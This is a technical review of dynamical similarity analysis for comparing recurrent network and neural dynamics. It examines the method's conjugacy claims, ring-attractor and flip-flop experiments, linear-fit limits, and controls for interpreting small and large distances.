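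*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) nevertheless found DSA more robust to noise in its attractor analyses than Procrustes analysis and centred kernel alignment, another measure of shape, but it offers this robustness only as a plausible reason for DSA's better results on trained networks. Behrad and colleagues found that fastDSA could still detect the change from a line attractor to a ring attractor as they lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 855 to 0.6. A method that is robust in this sense still separates different systems when the data are noisy, but it may also give a nonzero distance between a clean and a noisy recording of the same system.

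The row on phase randomisation is consistent with a control in the original paper. Ostrow and colleagues applied Procrustes analysis to the power spectra of their two sine-wave networks and got an angular distance of 1.41, although DSA scored the networks as highly similar. Datasets with the same power spectra and cross-spectra always give equal fits, but datasets with different spectra can also do so, because whitening removes differences in amplitude that affect a direct comparison of the spectra.

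### The claim that the score measures conjugacy

Ostrow and colleagues write that the alignment step measures how far two systems are from being homeomorphic, and that DSA quantifies how far they are from being conjugate. A homeomorphism is a continuous invertible map with a continuous inverse. The state spaces of any two networks with the same number of real-valued units are homeomorphic, so the term taken literally would be too weak to be of interest. Ostrow and colleagues presumably mean topologically conjugate. In their earlier preprint, they said only that DSA "could be thought of" in this way and left the proof to future work.

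Later papers have repeated the stronger claim. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) chose DSA on the grounds that it captures topological structure and is invariant to individual differences in geometry. Behrad and colleagues say that fastDSA estimates topological conjugacy, and they claim "strict invariance" to deformations that preserve topology.

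A distance from topological conjugacy would have to be zero for every topologically conjugate pair. Chen and colleagues recall the standard result that two linear systems in continuous time are topologically equivalent if they have the same numbers of eigenvalues with positive, negative and zero real parts. (This needs a restriction when some real parts are zero, as the two-number memory and the integrator showed.) So a system that decays straight to its fixed point is topologically the same as one that spirals in. Suppose the first multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step and the second also rotates it by 1 radian. With equal noise in all directions, whitening changes neither matrix, and the DSA distance between the two systems is 1.22 (57 degrees as an angle) rather than zero.

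Smooth conjugacy is a better candidate because it preserves the eigenvalues at fixed points. Chen and colleagues note that for linear systems it is the same as linear similarity. Full-rank DSA gives zero for two smoothly conjugate linear systems if corresponding noise drives them and we record every unit without measurement noise. For nonlinear systems, whether DSA treats smoothly conjugate systems as the same depends on how the fit responds to a curved change of coordinates, which is a question for experiments as well as theory.

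Even a perfect alignment of two matrices isn't enough to identify the map h between the original networks. Chen and colleagues point out that if H₀ aligns two linear systems exactly, then so does H₀ followed or preceded by any invertible matrix that commutes with the corresponding system. They aligned pairs of nonlinear networks built to be linearly related, and in some training runs the alignment matched the linearisations at the origin almost perfectly but mismatched the other fixed points. They prove that other linear approximations, including expansions in basis functions, have the same problem unless they are exact.

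### A ring attractor, bent and cut

The best-known evidence that DSA ignores nonlinear deformations comes from a ring attractor. In the network that Ostrow and colleagues simulated, a localised bump of activity moves round a ring of 100 to 250 neurons at a roughly constant speed. They kept the simulated synaptic activations s and passed each one through a sigmoid,

r = 1/(1 + exp(−βs)),

with β ranging from 0.1 to 4. For small β the sigmoid is almost a straight line over the range of s. As β grows, the bump in r becomes narrower and the ring bends out of its plane. In the preprint, the share of variance in the first two principal components fell from 99% to about 30%.

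Ostrow and colleagues compared the recording at each β with the one at β = 0.1, using a lag of 10 and a rank of 1000. The DSA score stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance rose. They suggested that approximation or numerical error might explain the nonzero DSA scores. The preprint reports a standard deviation of 0.0175 for DSA and 0.13 for Procrustes. These aren't quite comparable, since the first pools all trials and all values of β, and the second is taken across trials at each value. A standard deviation also doesn't measure a constant offset from zero.

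The test is easier than it looks, because on an ideal ring the sigmoid has the same effect as a linear remixing of the neurons. Let φᵢ be the position of neuron i on the ring and θ(t) the position of the bump. If the bump keeps its shape as it moves, then

sᵢ(t) = b(φᵢ − θ(t)) and rᵢ(t) = c(φᵢ − θ(t)),

where b is the original shape of the bump and c is its shape after the sigmoid. Both shapes are sums of the same waves round the ring (one cycle, two cycles, three cycles and so on) with different amplitudes. If the neurons are evenly spaced, there is a fixed matrix that multiplies each wave by the ratio of its two amplitudes, and this matrix turns s into r at every moment. It is invertible as long as no wave has amplitude zero in either shape.

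The ideal full-rank score is therefore zero for every β, however strongly the sigmoid bends the ring. Canonical correlation analysis, which compares shapes but also allows invertible linear transformations, would give a score that is likewise constant across β. Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections, so it is a weak baseline here. The experiment confirms an invariance that follows from linear algebra, and it tests nonlinear invariance only to the extent that noise distorts the bump. The bent circle in the section on fitting behaved differently because bending added a wave that the flat circle did not have.

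The high rank also makes a small angle hard to interpret. With 10 copies of each neuron, the delay vectors have 1,000 to 2,500 entries, so a rank of 1000 keeps a large part of the noise. An original calculation illustrates the problem with 100 channels, of which two carry a clean rotation and 98 carry independent white noise, fitted with 10 copies at full rank. The noise contributes a large block to A that only shifts old values down the delay vector, and this block is the same for any two such recordings. If the rotations in the two recordings differ by a quarter of a turn per step, the angular DSA distance is still at most 0.067. The noise in the ring network isn't white and independent across neurons, so this calculation doesn't explain the reported scores, but it shows that scores of 0.05 to 0.12 at rank 1000 need not mean that the dynamics are nearly the same.

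For the opposite test, Ostrow and colleagues cut the ring by removing c neurons from a network in which connections reach across l neurons. They defined α = 1 − c/l, so the ring is complete at α = 1. They describe the network at lower values as a line attractor that becomes less curved as α falls to 0. They compared each network with the one at α = 0, using 10 delays and a rank of 100. The score stayed near 0 for most of the range, rose at around α = 0.9 and reached almost π/2. They found the same pattern with much larger fits.

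All the networks below α = 1 are line attractors by this description, so a measure of topology should not change until the ring closes. Ostrow and colleagues expected a slightly early jump because the data are noisy. A slightly early jump is plausible, since at α = 0.9 the connections still reach across the small gap and may carry the bump over it. In their replication, Behrad and colleagues report the sharp rise at the transition to α = 1 in the text but at around α = 0.7 in the figure caption, which is harder to attribute to a small gap.

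The jump reaches an angle close to π/2. By the inequality in the previous section, this is possible only if the average eigenvalue of at least one fitted matrix is close to zero (compared with the size of its entries) or if the two averages have opposite signs. If the fit kept only well-predicted directions, a bump that moves only slightly between samples would give two matrices close to the identity, and so a small angle. The jump therefore involves a change in most of the 100 fitted directions, not just the few that describe the position of the bump. DSA detected a real difference between the networks, but the score alone doesn't show that this difference was topological.

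The supplement to the preprint contains a further deformation test, on a two-dimensional line attractor with the equation

ẋ = A tanh(βx) + u + ε,

where u is an input of ±1 and ε is noise. Ostrow and colleagues treat β as a parameter that bends the attractor, and report that DSA is invariant to it. But substituting y = βx gives ẏ = β(A tanh(y) + u + ε). Apart from the strength of the noise, this is the system with β = 1 running β times as fast. Without the input, activity returns to the line at a rate proportional to β, so systems with different β are orbitally equivalent but not smoothly conjugate. A flat score here is evidence that DSA failed to register a change of speed. Fine sampling may be the reason. With steps of 0.01, which they use for their bistable model, raising β from 0.1 to 1 moves the relevant eigenvalue only from 0.999 to 0.990.

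### Systems with a known conjugacy

Godara and colleagues constructed exact conjugates of one-dimensional maps and checked whether DSA treated each map and its conjugate as the same.

Two of their three experiments replace the delay embedding with *extended dynamic mode decomposition*, which fits a matrix to a list of observables chosen in advance, called a dictionary. Ostrow and colleagues say that DSA could be used with other embeddings. The systems are ten logistic maps x → kx(1 − x), with k running from 2, where the map settles at a fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic. The dictionary contains a constant and pairs of sines and cosines.

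Godara and colleagues calculated the DSA distances between all pairs of maps in their original coordinates, then rewrote the maps on one side of each comparison in the coordinates h(x) = x + θ sin(πx) and calculated the distances again. If the change of coordinates did not affect DSA, the two tables of distances would agree. The correlation between them fell below 0.5 as θ rose from 0 to 0.30, while the correlation for their own conjugacy-based method stayed close to 1. When they rewrote both sides in the same new coordinates, DSA again identified matching maps, so it may still work for recordings that have all passed through the same distortion.

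The second experiment changes only the dictionary and keeps the maps and coordinates the same. One side uses sines and cosines and the other uses Legendre polynomials, with 25 functions each. The correlation with the reference distances was 0.671. Godara and colleagues also built a series of dictionaries between these two and found that DSA's error grew almost linearly with the distance between the spaces the dictionaries span. Few users would deliberately fit two networks with different dictionaries, but truncation can cause a milder version of the same mismatch because the standard fit chooses its principal directions separately for each recording.

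Both experiments measure whether DSA preserves a pattern of distances, and a high correlation would be compatible with conjugate pairs scoring well above zero. The third experiment looks at the scores of conjugate pairs directly, and it uses delays. The reference systems are contractions towards ½,

y → ½ + r(y − ½), with r = 0.5 or 0.8,

and each twin is the same contraction in coordinates distorted by a sine wave. An amplitude a between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the distortion, and a whole number n sets how many times it oscillates across the interval. Godara and colleagues simulated 50 trajectories of 150 steps for each system and fitted them with 100 delayed copies at rank 20.

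The DSA score was 0 without distortion and rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 with appreciable distortion, while the paper's own method stayed below about 0.08. The paper divides the DSA score by the square root of the rank, so its scores of 0.5 to 0.8 correspond to distances of about 2.2 to 3.6 as defined here. Changing the rank doesn't remove the effect. With a = 0.5 and n = 4, the undivided distance was roughly the same at every rank from 5 to 99.

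### Why the two sets of tests disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Ostrow and colleagues accept a score that is low and hardly changes as the ring bends, even though it never reaches zero. The theoretical claim that conjugate systems have distance zero is stricter. But this difference in standards can't fully explain the disagreement, because Godara and colleagues also test only whether the score stays flat in the contraction experiment, and they find that it changes.

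A more important difference between the systems is that the bump on the ring already contains the waves that the sigmoid amplifies, and these can be recorded from a hundred or more neurons. A contraction recorded through one channel, however, has few components, so anything a distortion adds is easy to detect. The contraction data also contain no noise, which could hide a small added component or enlarge both fitted matrices with a shared block.

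Godara and colleagues also describe a different delay-based fit, in which they project the delay vectors onto the leading principal directions but do not divide by the singular values, so their coordinates appear to be unwhitened, unlike those of standard DSA. This matters for their argument that orthogonal alignments are too restrictive. They show that a conjugacy h induces an orthogonal transformation of observables exactly when it maps the probability distribution used to measure the first system's observables onto the one used for the second.

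Whitening measures the size of an observable by its mean square over the recorded states. If the second recording contains h(x) wherever the first contains x, the condition holds automatically, because the mean square of u(h(x)) over the first recording equals the mean square of u(y) over the second. With whitened data and a complete set of observables, an orthogonal alignment would therefore be enough for corresponding recordings of conjugate systems. But DSA's observables are not complete, and h can turn linear functions of the delays into nonlinear ones that the fit does not include.

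That remaining problem is enough for the contraction result to hold. Let u be the deviation from the fixed point in the undistorted coordinates, so that u shrinks by a factor r at every step. The distortion is symmetric about ½, so close to the fixed point the twin's recorded deviation is a combination of u, u³, u⁵ and so on, which shrink by factors of r, r³, r⁵ and so on. All these factors are Koopman eigenvalues of both systems, but the reference system's recording contains only r and the eigenvalue 1, which comes from the constant ½ that both recordings share. Neither whitening nor an orthogonal alignment can change eigenvalues, so the distance at full rank can't be zero.

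An original calculation gives a rough size. It assumes that the distorted recording is u + κu³, both recordings have their fixed points subtracted, and the starting values of u are spread evenly on both sides of 0. It uses long trials, full-rank fits with whitening, and a reference matrix padded with a zero row and column.

| r | Eigenvalues, reference | Eigenvalues, distorted | DSA distance | Angle |
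|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.512 | 0.51 | 29° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.44 | 32° |

Without noise, any nonzero κ produces the full distance, because whitening scales the cubic component up to the same variance as the linear one. With unwhitened coordinates, the score can grow gradually with the distortion, as it did in the experiment. Noise or a lower rank would hide a sufficiently small cubic component, keeping the score near zero. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same curved readout because one had cleaner recordings.

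This argument doesn't apply to the two logistic map experiments. Whitening might well improve DSA's correlations there, since 25 observables come closer to a complete set than a single coordinate does. But it can't make the two dictionaries span the same space, so it is unlikely to restore perfect agreement.

The optimiser may account for some of the reported distance. Godara and colleagues used Riemannian optimisation, which searches only orthogonal matrices, and chose the starting point from the spectra. In solver tests by Behrad and colleagues, a Riemannian method often failed to find a zero distance between matrices larger than 2 × 2. Those tests used a different starting point, so their failure rates may not apply here, but a lower bound on each distance would have shown whether the optimiser was responsible.

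No published study seems to run both kinds of test under the same conditions. Behrad and colleagues come closest. They repeat the bending and cutting of the ring, and they also test the two nonlinear systems with equal eigenvalues and different eigenvectors. Their alignment methods separate these two systems, which they present as an advantage. But linear systems with the same distinct eigenvalues are conjugate, so a method that separates them is not invariant under conjugacy. If the two nonlinear systems are conjugate too, the experiment is a counterexample to the invariance they claim for the ring.

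The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on a trained network. One could randomly rotate its recorded states, replace each coordinate x by x + κx³, and rotate them again. For positive κ this is a smooth conjugacy, and the second rotation would prevent the symmetry that helped DSA on the ring. The standard whitened fit would then give a score for each κ. These scores should be compared with the score between two halves of the original recording, which shows how far sampling error alone can raise the distance, and with the scores between independently trained networks.

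## Judging a small distance between two networks

The best-known small DSA distances come from the 3-bit flip-flop, a memory task. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks on it, found distances close to zero between them, and concluded that the networks have equivalent dynamics. Their conclusion is probably right, but its main support is a separate analysis of fixed points, since networks that store the bits in quite different ways can also have distances close to zero between them.

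### The flip-flop study

Each network had 50 units and was either a plain recurrent network or one of three gated designs (LSTM, GRU or UGRNN), in which extra signals control how much of its old value each unit keeps. The activation function, learning rate and random seed also varied. Ostrow and colleagues kept a network only if its mean squared error was below 0.05. They ran all the networks on the same 64 input sequences, reduced the recorded states to 10 principal components, and fitted the reduced states with 75 delays at rank 100.

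Procrustes analysis grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, but the groups intermingled under DSA. Ostrow and colleagues measured this by training a linear classifier to predict a network's architecture or activation function from its distances to the other networks. The classifier's accuracy was high with the Procrustes distances and close to chance with the DSA distances.

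Chance accuracy means the DSA distances carry little information about architecture. The networks' dynamics could still differ, because a score that gave nearly the same small number for every pair of networks, whatever their dynamics, would also leave the classifier at chance.

Ostrow and colleagues base their conclusion that the dynamics are equivalent on the fixed-point analysis by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, described in the first section. That analysis followed states nudged off the eight fixed points, so its result doesn't depend on the covariances of activity recorded during the task. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied a different set of networks. Running the same analysis on a few dozen of the 240 networks would test whether the result holds for them too. The graphs from Maheswaranathan and colleagues also leave out how fast activity settles, so they support a shared layout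 of fixed points but not smooth conjugacy.

Some pairs of networks cannot be conjugate as a whole, because topological conjugacy requires state spaces of equal dimension. An LSTM stores two numbers per unit, so an LSTM with 50 units has a 100-dimensional state space, while a plain network with 50 units has a 50-dimensional one. Any equivalence between them can only hold on some lower-dimensional set of states that the activity settles onto.

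### What the shared inputs already determine

The first three principal components held 95.9% of the variance on average, and presumably they encode the three remembered bits. All the networks received the same pulses, so every accurate network remembers the same bits at the same moments. If each recording were only an invertible linear mixture of the three bits, full-rank DSA would give a distance of zero between any two accurate networks, however they stored the bits.

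The pulses also fix the fitted eigenvalues. Suppose that at each step a channel receives a pulse with probability q, with a random sign. The stored bit then has variance 1 and autocovariance

R(k) = (1 − q)ᵏ,

because the bit is unchanged if no pulse arrives in k steps and unrelated to its old value otherwise. The best linear prediction of the next value is 1 − q times the present one, and further delays don't improve it. With q = 0.05 the fitted eigenvalue is 0.95, although an undisturbed memory has a Koopman eigenvalue of 1. Doubling the pulse rate would change the fit to 0.90 without any change to the network.

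A leaky integrator driven by random noise,

y(t+1) = 0.95 y(t) + noise,

has the same autocovariance once the noise is scaled to give variance 1. It has a single fixed point and loses half its contents in about 14 steps, while the memory has two stable states and loses nothing. Long recordings of the two have a DSA distance of zero at any number of delays. (Adding the pulses as a known input, as InputDSA does, still gives the memory a coefficient of 0.95, because a pulse erases the old value instead of adding to it.) This is the problem of the logistic map and white noise again, in a task that people actually use.

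A leaky integrator can't perform the flip-flop task, so the accuracy threshold excludes it. The threshold doesn't exclude every alternative, though. Compare two ways of storing one bit, where u is the input:

x(t+1) = (1 − |u|) x(t) + u,

x(t+1) = (1 − |u|) (3x(t) − x(t)³)/2 + u.

Without input, every value of x is a fixed point of the first system, which is therefore a line attractor. The second has stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. If both start at 0 and receive pulses of ±1, their activity is identical at every step, so no method that uses only these recordings can tell them apart. A weaker pulse separates them. If both are at −1 and receive a pulse of 0.6, both move to 0.2. The line attractor stays there, while the other system rises above 0.99 within six steps.

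A gated network could implement something close to the first system. The fixed-point analysis is what makes this unlikely for the trained networks.

The number of delays makes small distances easier still to obtain. At full rank, an original calculation shows that the whitened fits to two such bits with different pulse rates differ, in suitable coordinates, in only one of p rows, where p is the number of delayed copies. The other rows record only that old values move down the stack. The angle between the fits is therefore at most

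arccos((p − 2)/(p − 1)),

which for p = 75 is 0.165 radians, or about 9 degrees. This bound covers a bit that takes a new random value at every step and a bit that almost never changes. On a scale that in practice runs to about 1.57, one of these has no memory, the other has a nearly perfect one, and the score would look small.

Ostrow and colleagues kept 100 of 750 directions, so the bound doesn't carry over exactly. Truncation keeps the slow patterns within the 75-step window, and the fit still mostly shifts these patterns along it. They concluded from a sweep over ten networks that the exact rank and number of delays are unimportant, but the sweep measured how well the fits predicted the data, not whether the distance could separate two mechanisms.

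### Several attractors and one linear model

When its inputs are switched off, the network follows a fixed rule. For each of its eight stable fixed points, we can define an observable that is 1 in that point's basin of attraction and 0 everywhere else. Activity never leaves a basin, so this observable keeps its value at every step and is a Koopman eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. The eight basins therefore give eight linearly independent eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1, whereas a network with a single stable fixed point that attracts every state has only constant functions as eigenfunctions with that eigenvalue. More generally, Mezić describes how level sets of eigenfunctions can define a system's invariant sets.

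Linear functions of the activity capture only part of this. If the stored bits b₁, b₂ and b₃ each equal −1 or 1, every function of the eight memories is a combination of eight basic ones: the constant, the three bits, the three products of two bits, and the product b₁b₂b₃. When the fixed points lie exactly at the corners of a cube, linear functions of the activity give the constant and the three bits but none of the four products. A solid block of fixed points, which could store three graded values, would give the same linear functions. A linear fit therefore can't determine the number of memories, and a small distance is no evidence that two networks have the same number.

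The basin observables also jump at the boundaries between basins, and continuous observables can't replace them. Let φ be a continuous eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ. At a fixed point p, φ(p) = λφ(p), so φ(p) = 0 unless λ = 1. If λ = 1, φ is constant along each trajectory and, by continuity, has the same value at the fixed point the trajectory converges to. When every trajectory converges to one of finitely many fixed points, φ takes only finitely many values, so on a connected state space it is constant. In both cases φ has the same value at all eight memories.

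Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove a much more general result about *immersions*. An immersion is a map F that carries each trajectory of one system onto a trajectory of another, and it need not have an inverse. The *ω-limit set* of a trajectory is the set of states that the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. It can be a fixed point or a limit cycle, for example. They prove that, under certain conditions, a continuous immersion into a finite-dimensional linear system maps all the ω-limit sets of the original system onto a single one.

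Their setting is a continuous-time system on a path-connected region that no trajectory leaves, with solutions that are unique and depend continuously on the starting state. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, state the remaining conditions:

- There is more than one ω-limit set, and there are at most countably many.
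- Every forward trajectory is *precompact*, which in ordinary state spaces means that it stays bounded and doesn't approach a missing edge of the region.

A continuous-time flip-flop network meets these conditions if it has saturating units, no input and isolated fixed points, and every trajectory ends at a fixed point. In such a network, if a finite set of continuous observables evolved exactly linearly, each observable would have the same value at all eight memories.

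The number of limit sets causes the difficulty, not nonlinearity as such. Liu and colleagues give the example of a planar system with a stable limit cycle around an unstable fixed point. With the fixed point removed, the rest of the plane has a one-to-one linear immersion into three dimensions. They also show that the restriction does not apply to discontinuous immersions. For example, a one-dimensional system with fixed points at −1, 0 and 1 has a one-to-one linear immersion into the plane that jumps at the fixed points.

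Researchers had often claimed that no system with several isolated fixed points can have a smooth, one-to-one linear model. Arathoon and Kvalheim disprove this for state spaces of every dimension above one. They start with the linear system

ẋ = y, ẏ = x, ż = 0

in three dimensions, which preserves every horizontal plane. They take the planes z = 0 and z = 1, cut one quadrant out of each, and join what remains by a smooth sheet made of whole trajectories. The resulting surface is a smoothly bent plane, and the motion on it has exactly two fixed points, one at each height. The height z is a smooth eigenfunction that keeps its value along every trajectory and still differs between the two fixed points.

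This doesn't contradict the theorem, because some trajectories on the surface run off to infinity. It also doesn't help with memory networks, because both fixed points are saddles and neither would hold a memory against noise. Flip-flop networks have several stable fixed points and trajectories that run from one fixed point to another, and Arathoon and Kvalheim list both features as obstructions to such models.

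DSA's delay vectors contain the measured activity itself, which differs between memories. A linear model that includes the state in this way is called a *super-linearization*. *Linearizability of flows by embeddings* (2023) explains that a strong form of super-linearization exists exactly when the state's coordinates belong to a finite-dimensional space of functions that the Koopman operators map into itself. For a network that meets the conditions above, no such space of continuous functions exists, so a finite DSA fit that keeps the memories apart must get some of the motion wrong.

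The error in a linear fit depends on the recording. In the two-state system above without input, x becomes (3x − x³)/2 at each step. If many trials start evenly spread between −1 and 1 and last one step, the least-squares multiplier is 1.2, because states move away from 0. If the trials are long, nearly all the data lie at −1 and 1, and the multiplier approaches 1. A small distance between two such networks may therefore reflect only the use of long trials for both.

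Liu and colleagues find that flexible methods, which learn the observables as well as the matrix, have the opposite problem. As the sample grows and the sampling interval shrinks, the learned functions converge to ones that merge all the limit sets. The usual advice, which they trace to earlier numerical work, is to fit each basin separately. For a flip-flop network, this means starting it near one memory with the inputs off and comparing its return to that memory with another network's return to the corresponding memory.

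### How later studies read small distances

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* tests DSA on networks whose training should make them similar to different degrees. The main task combines three subtasks, in which a network compares two stimuli and chooses the stronger or the weaker one according to a rule. The reference group learned the main task directly. Other groups first practised some or all of the subtasks, and in most of these groups only the input weights could change afterwards. A further group received no training. Each group had 72 networks. Each comparison was between networks with the same hyperparameters, and DSA used 33 delays spaced 6 steps apart.

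As predicted, DSA placed the untrained networks furthest from the reference group, followed by those with partial practice and then those with full practice. Procrustes analysis and centred kernel alignment did not give this order. This is good evidence that DSA can rank groups, but DSA did not resolve finer differences, such as that between practising one subtask and practising two.

The study also claims that DSA links activity to computation, because networks with more similar activity had more similar accuracy. The relationship across 3,456 pairs was positive, but it explained only 12% of the variance (R² = 0.12). The pairs also aren't independent, since they reuse the same networks in eight training schedules and six periods of training. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that two networks perform the same computation. The study argues that its tasks are too simple to allow several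 strategies. That may be true of those tasks, but *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised and reinforcement learning lead networks to different attractors on the same decision task.

Untrained networks using Mamba, a recent architecture for processing sequences, were about as close to the reference group as all the trained Mamba groups except the networks that learned the main task through their input weights alone. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* suggests that Mamba works here like a *reservoir*, a network that keeps its random internal dynamics while only the later layers learn. The paper describes this result as exploratory and in need of confirmation.

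If shared inputs dominate the activity of both trained and untrained networks, the distance between them will also be small, even if training has changed how the network responds to a disturbance. Supporting the claim requires an intervention, such as freezing everything in an untrained Mamba network except the layers after the hidden state and checking whether it still learns the task. None of the groups in the comparison did this.

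In a simpler test, the same study added different random noise to two copies of the same chaotic trajectory and reduced the noise in steps. Across 1,400 comparisons, the DSA score changed least, by 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes analysis and 0.045 for centred kernel alignment. But it also stayed furthest from zero, even though the underlying trajectory was the same. It therefore makes little sense to set an absolute threshold below which a DSA score counts as "the same dynamics".

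Judging a small distance correctly matters more when a network is compared with a brain. In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to control a simulated primate arm and compared them with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making the same movements. Some networks learned by supervised learning, which tells a network the correct output, and others by reinforcement learning, which only rewards success. The preprint reports that only the reinforcement-trained networks matched the monkeys in both the geometry and the dynamics of their activity. A conference version makes the weaker claim that they matched best.

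A measure like DSA can support the cautious version of the claim, which ranks two sets of models. Codol and colleagues take their results to support the hypothesis that monkeys acquire their motor control through something akin to reinforcement learning. Such a measure can't show this, because two training methods are a small sample of the possible ones and different learning rules can lead to similar final dynamics.

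The simulated arm is also a possible confound. The match depended on giving it realistic mechanics, and the networks and monkeys both receive feedback from a limb. Networks that control a model arm can show rotating activity even without recurrent connections, because the feedback itself rotates. Codol and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on a similarity score, and it supports the claim about neural control more strongly than a small distance does. When they disturbed the movement, the monkeys and the reinforcement-trained networks adapted in similar ways, but the supervised networks did not.

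### Controls for a small distance

The easiest control is an untrained network with the same architecture and initial weight scale, run on the same inputs. For the flip-flop task, one can also apply DSA to the three target outputs in place of a network's activity. If the networks are no closer to each other than to these target signals, the small distance between them is not evidence of any similarity beyond performing the same task.

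Phase-randomising a recording means taking the Fourier transform of each channel, adding the same random phase to all channels at each frequency, and transforming back. In a flip-flop recording, this turns bits that switch between −1 and 1 into smoothly varying noise with no preferred values. DSA should still give a distance near zero between the randomised copy and the original, because their power spectra and cross-spectra are the same.

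The third control is a network that solves the task by a known, different mechanism. For the flip-flop task, one could build three copies of the line attractor above and mix their activity into 50 units.

| Control | Small distance | Large distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, same inputs | The inputs or the delays are enough to produce a small score, so the match says little about what the networks learned. | The inputs alone don't explain the match. Shared outputs still might. |
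| Phase-randomised copy | This is the expected result. The score can't tell the network from filtered noise. | The recording is too short or not stationary, or the phases differed between channels. Fix this before interpreting any score. |
| Network with a different mechanism | At these settings the score misses the difference, so a small distance can't rule that mechanism out. | The score detects the difference, so a small distance between two other networks is evidence that they don't differ in this way. |

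Ostrow and colleagues report a control of the last kind, but for a different task. DSA separated the first section's three decision models, which had matched average trajectories. The test used 100 networks of each kind, 200 noisy trials per network, 100 delays and rank 50. It shows that DSA can distinguish those mechanisms using noisy trials, but not that DSA would find a line attractor among the flip-flop networks, which had a different task and different settings.

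Comparisons between animals need a control for similar behaviour. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* trained recurrent networks on the monkeys' reaching task to check that similar movements do not trivially produce shared dynamics. It also compared two animals doing the same task with one animal doing two related tasks. If the distance within one animal were smaller, the score would mostly reflect which animal was recorded.

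Shuffling the time steps of a recording gives an upper reference for the distance. The shuffled copy has no dynamics, so its distance from the original shows how large the distance can get at the chosen settings. If that reference is 0.16, then a distance of 0.05 between two networks is about a third of the way to having no dynamics in common, and calling it "close to zero" would be misleading.

When two different mechanisms score as similar, adding noise to the state may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose both one-bit systems receive noise with standard deviation 0.1 at every step, together with pulses on 5% of steps. With one copy of the measurements, the fitted eigenvalue is 0.95 for the line attractor and about 0.94 for the two-state system, because the stored bit still dominates the variance. Repeating each input sequence many times and subtracting the average over the repeats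 works better, because it leaves only the response to noise. The fitted eigenvalue is then 0.95 for the line attractor, which keeps each disturbance until the next pulse, but close to 0 for the two-state system, which corrects it almost at once.

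## Judging a large distance between two networks

A large DSA distance means that no rotation or reflection brings the two fitted matrices into agreement. A difference in mechanism can cause this, but so can a nonlinear readout, or a difference in noise, speed or input between two copies of the same network.

### Three decision networks with the same average activity

The three decision models from the first section are the best evidence that DSA can detect a difference in mechanism. Ostrow and colleagues describe in their supplement how they matched the average trajectories. The first model has two stable states and follows

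ẋ₁ = ax₁³ + bx₁ + u + noise, with a < 0 < b,

where the input u is 0.1 or −0.1 and pushes activity towards one state or the other. The line attractor and the point attractor are linear, with a matrix F. At every step their input cancels the effect of F on the average and then moves the average to the first model's next value:

x(t+1) = x(t) + αF(x(t) − x̄(t)) + ȳ(t+1) − x̄(t) + noise.

Here α is the time step, x̄ is the system's own average over trials and ȳ is the average of the first model. Subtracting the averages shows what remains. The deviation e of a single trial from the average obeys

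e(t+1) = (I + αF)e(t) + noise,

so the input has dropped out and only F determines what happens to a deviation. With α = 0.01, a deviation along the line attractor keeps its size, while the slowest deviation in the point attractor shrinks by a factor of 0.995 per step, to 61% after 100 steps. In the model with two stable states, deviations grow near the starting point and shrink near the end.

DSA used these deviations to separate the three kinds of network, which Procrustes analysis of the averages could not do. Averaging over trials before running DSA removes the deviations, and DSA would have failed here too if it had received only the averages.

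The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because the supplement lists random parameters only for the model with two stable states and gives one fixed matrix for each linear model. The line attractor's eigenvectors are also 45 degrees apart, while the point attractor's are perpendicular, so part of the distance may come from this difference in angle rather than from the line of fixed points.

Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2025) made a harder version of the test in *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*. They tuned the noise as well as the input, so that three similar systems had the same average and the same covariance between units at every moment. Any method that compares activity one moment at a time therefore fails to distinguish them. The test is also fairer to DSA, because with equal covariances whitening rescales all three systems in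 the same way, and differences between the fits must come from how activity at one time depends on activity at another.

Their own measure, the *causal optimal transport distance*, compares whole trajectories. It pairs random trajectories of one system with random trajectories of the other and finds the smallest average squared gap, after a rotation or reflection of the state space. The pairing may not use the future of either trajectory. Suppose one neuron takes a tiny random step of size ε and then moves to a final value proportional to that step, while a second neuron stays at zero and then jumps to a random final value. Both final values have standard deviation σ. The trajectories look almost the same, but only the first neuron's final value is predictable halfway through. As ε shrinks, an ordinary transport distance goes to 0, while the causal distance stays large. (Nejatbakhsh and colleagues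 give its limit as σ. Their matrix factor for the first neuron doesn't reproduce its covariance, and with the correct factor the limit is √2 σ.)

Both the causal distance and DSA separated the three systems. However, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues show the DSA result at the best-performing number of delays and rank, and they warn that DSA can fail at other settings. They note that the delay window needs tuning and has to be long enough to capture nonlinear dynamics. A researcher comparing two unknown networks can't tell which settings perform best, because that requires already knowing which systems differ.

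Another test compared a model of motor cortex, in which preparatory activity precedes movement, with a system that contains only the movement-related output. As the preparatory activity was scaled down towards zero, the distances based on averages and momentary covariances also went to zero, but the DSA distance levelled off above zero. Whitening probably explains this, since it scales up faint components. This sensitivity is an advantage if preparation is the subject of the study, but a large DSA distance can evidently come from a very small part of the recorded activity.

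### The same network with different noise

In the appendix to their preprint, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) tested how DSA responds to noise. They simulated a single variable that keeps a fixed fraction of its value from step to step, with the sign reversed, and receives fresh noise. DSA separated the systems when they varied the fraction and held the variance constant, but not when they held the fraction at 0.3 and varied the noise level from 0.1 to 0.5.

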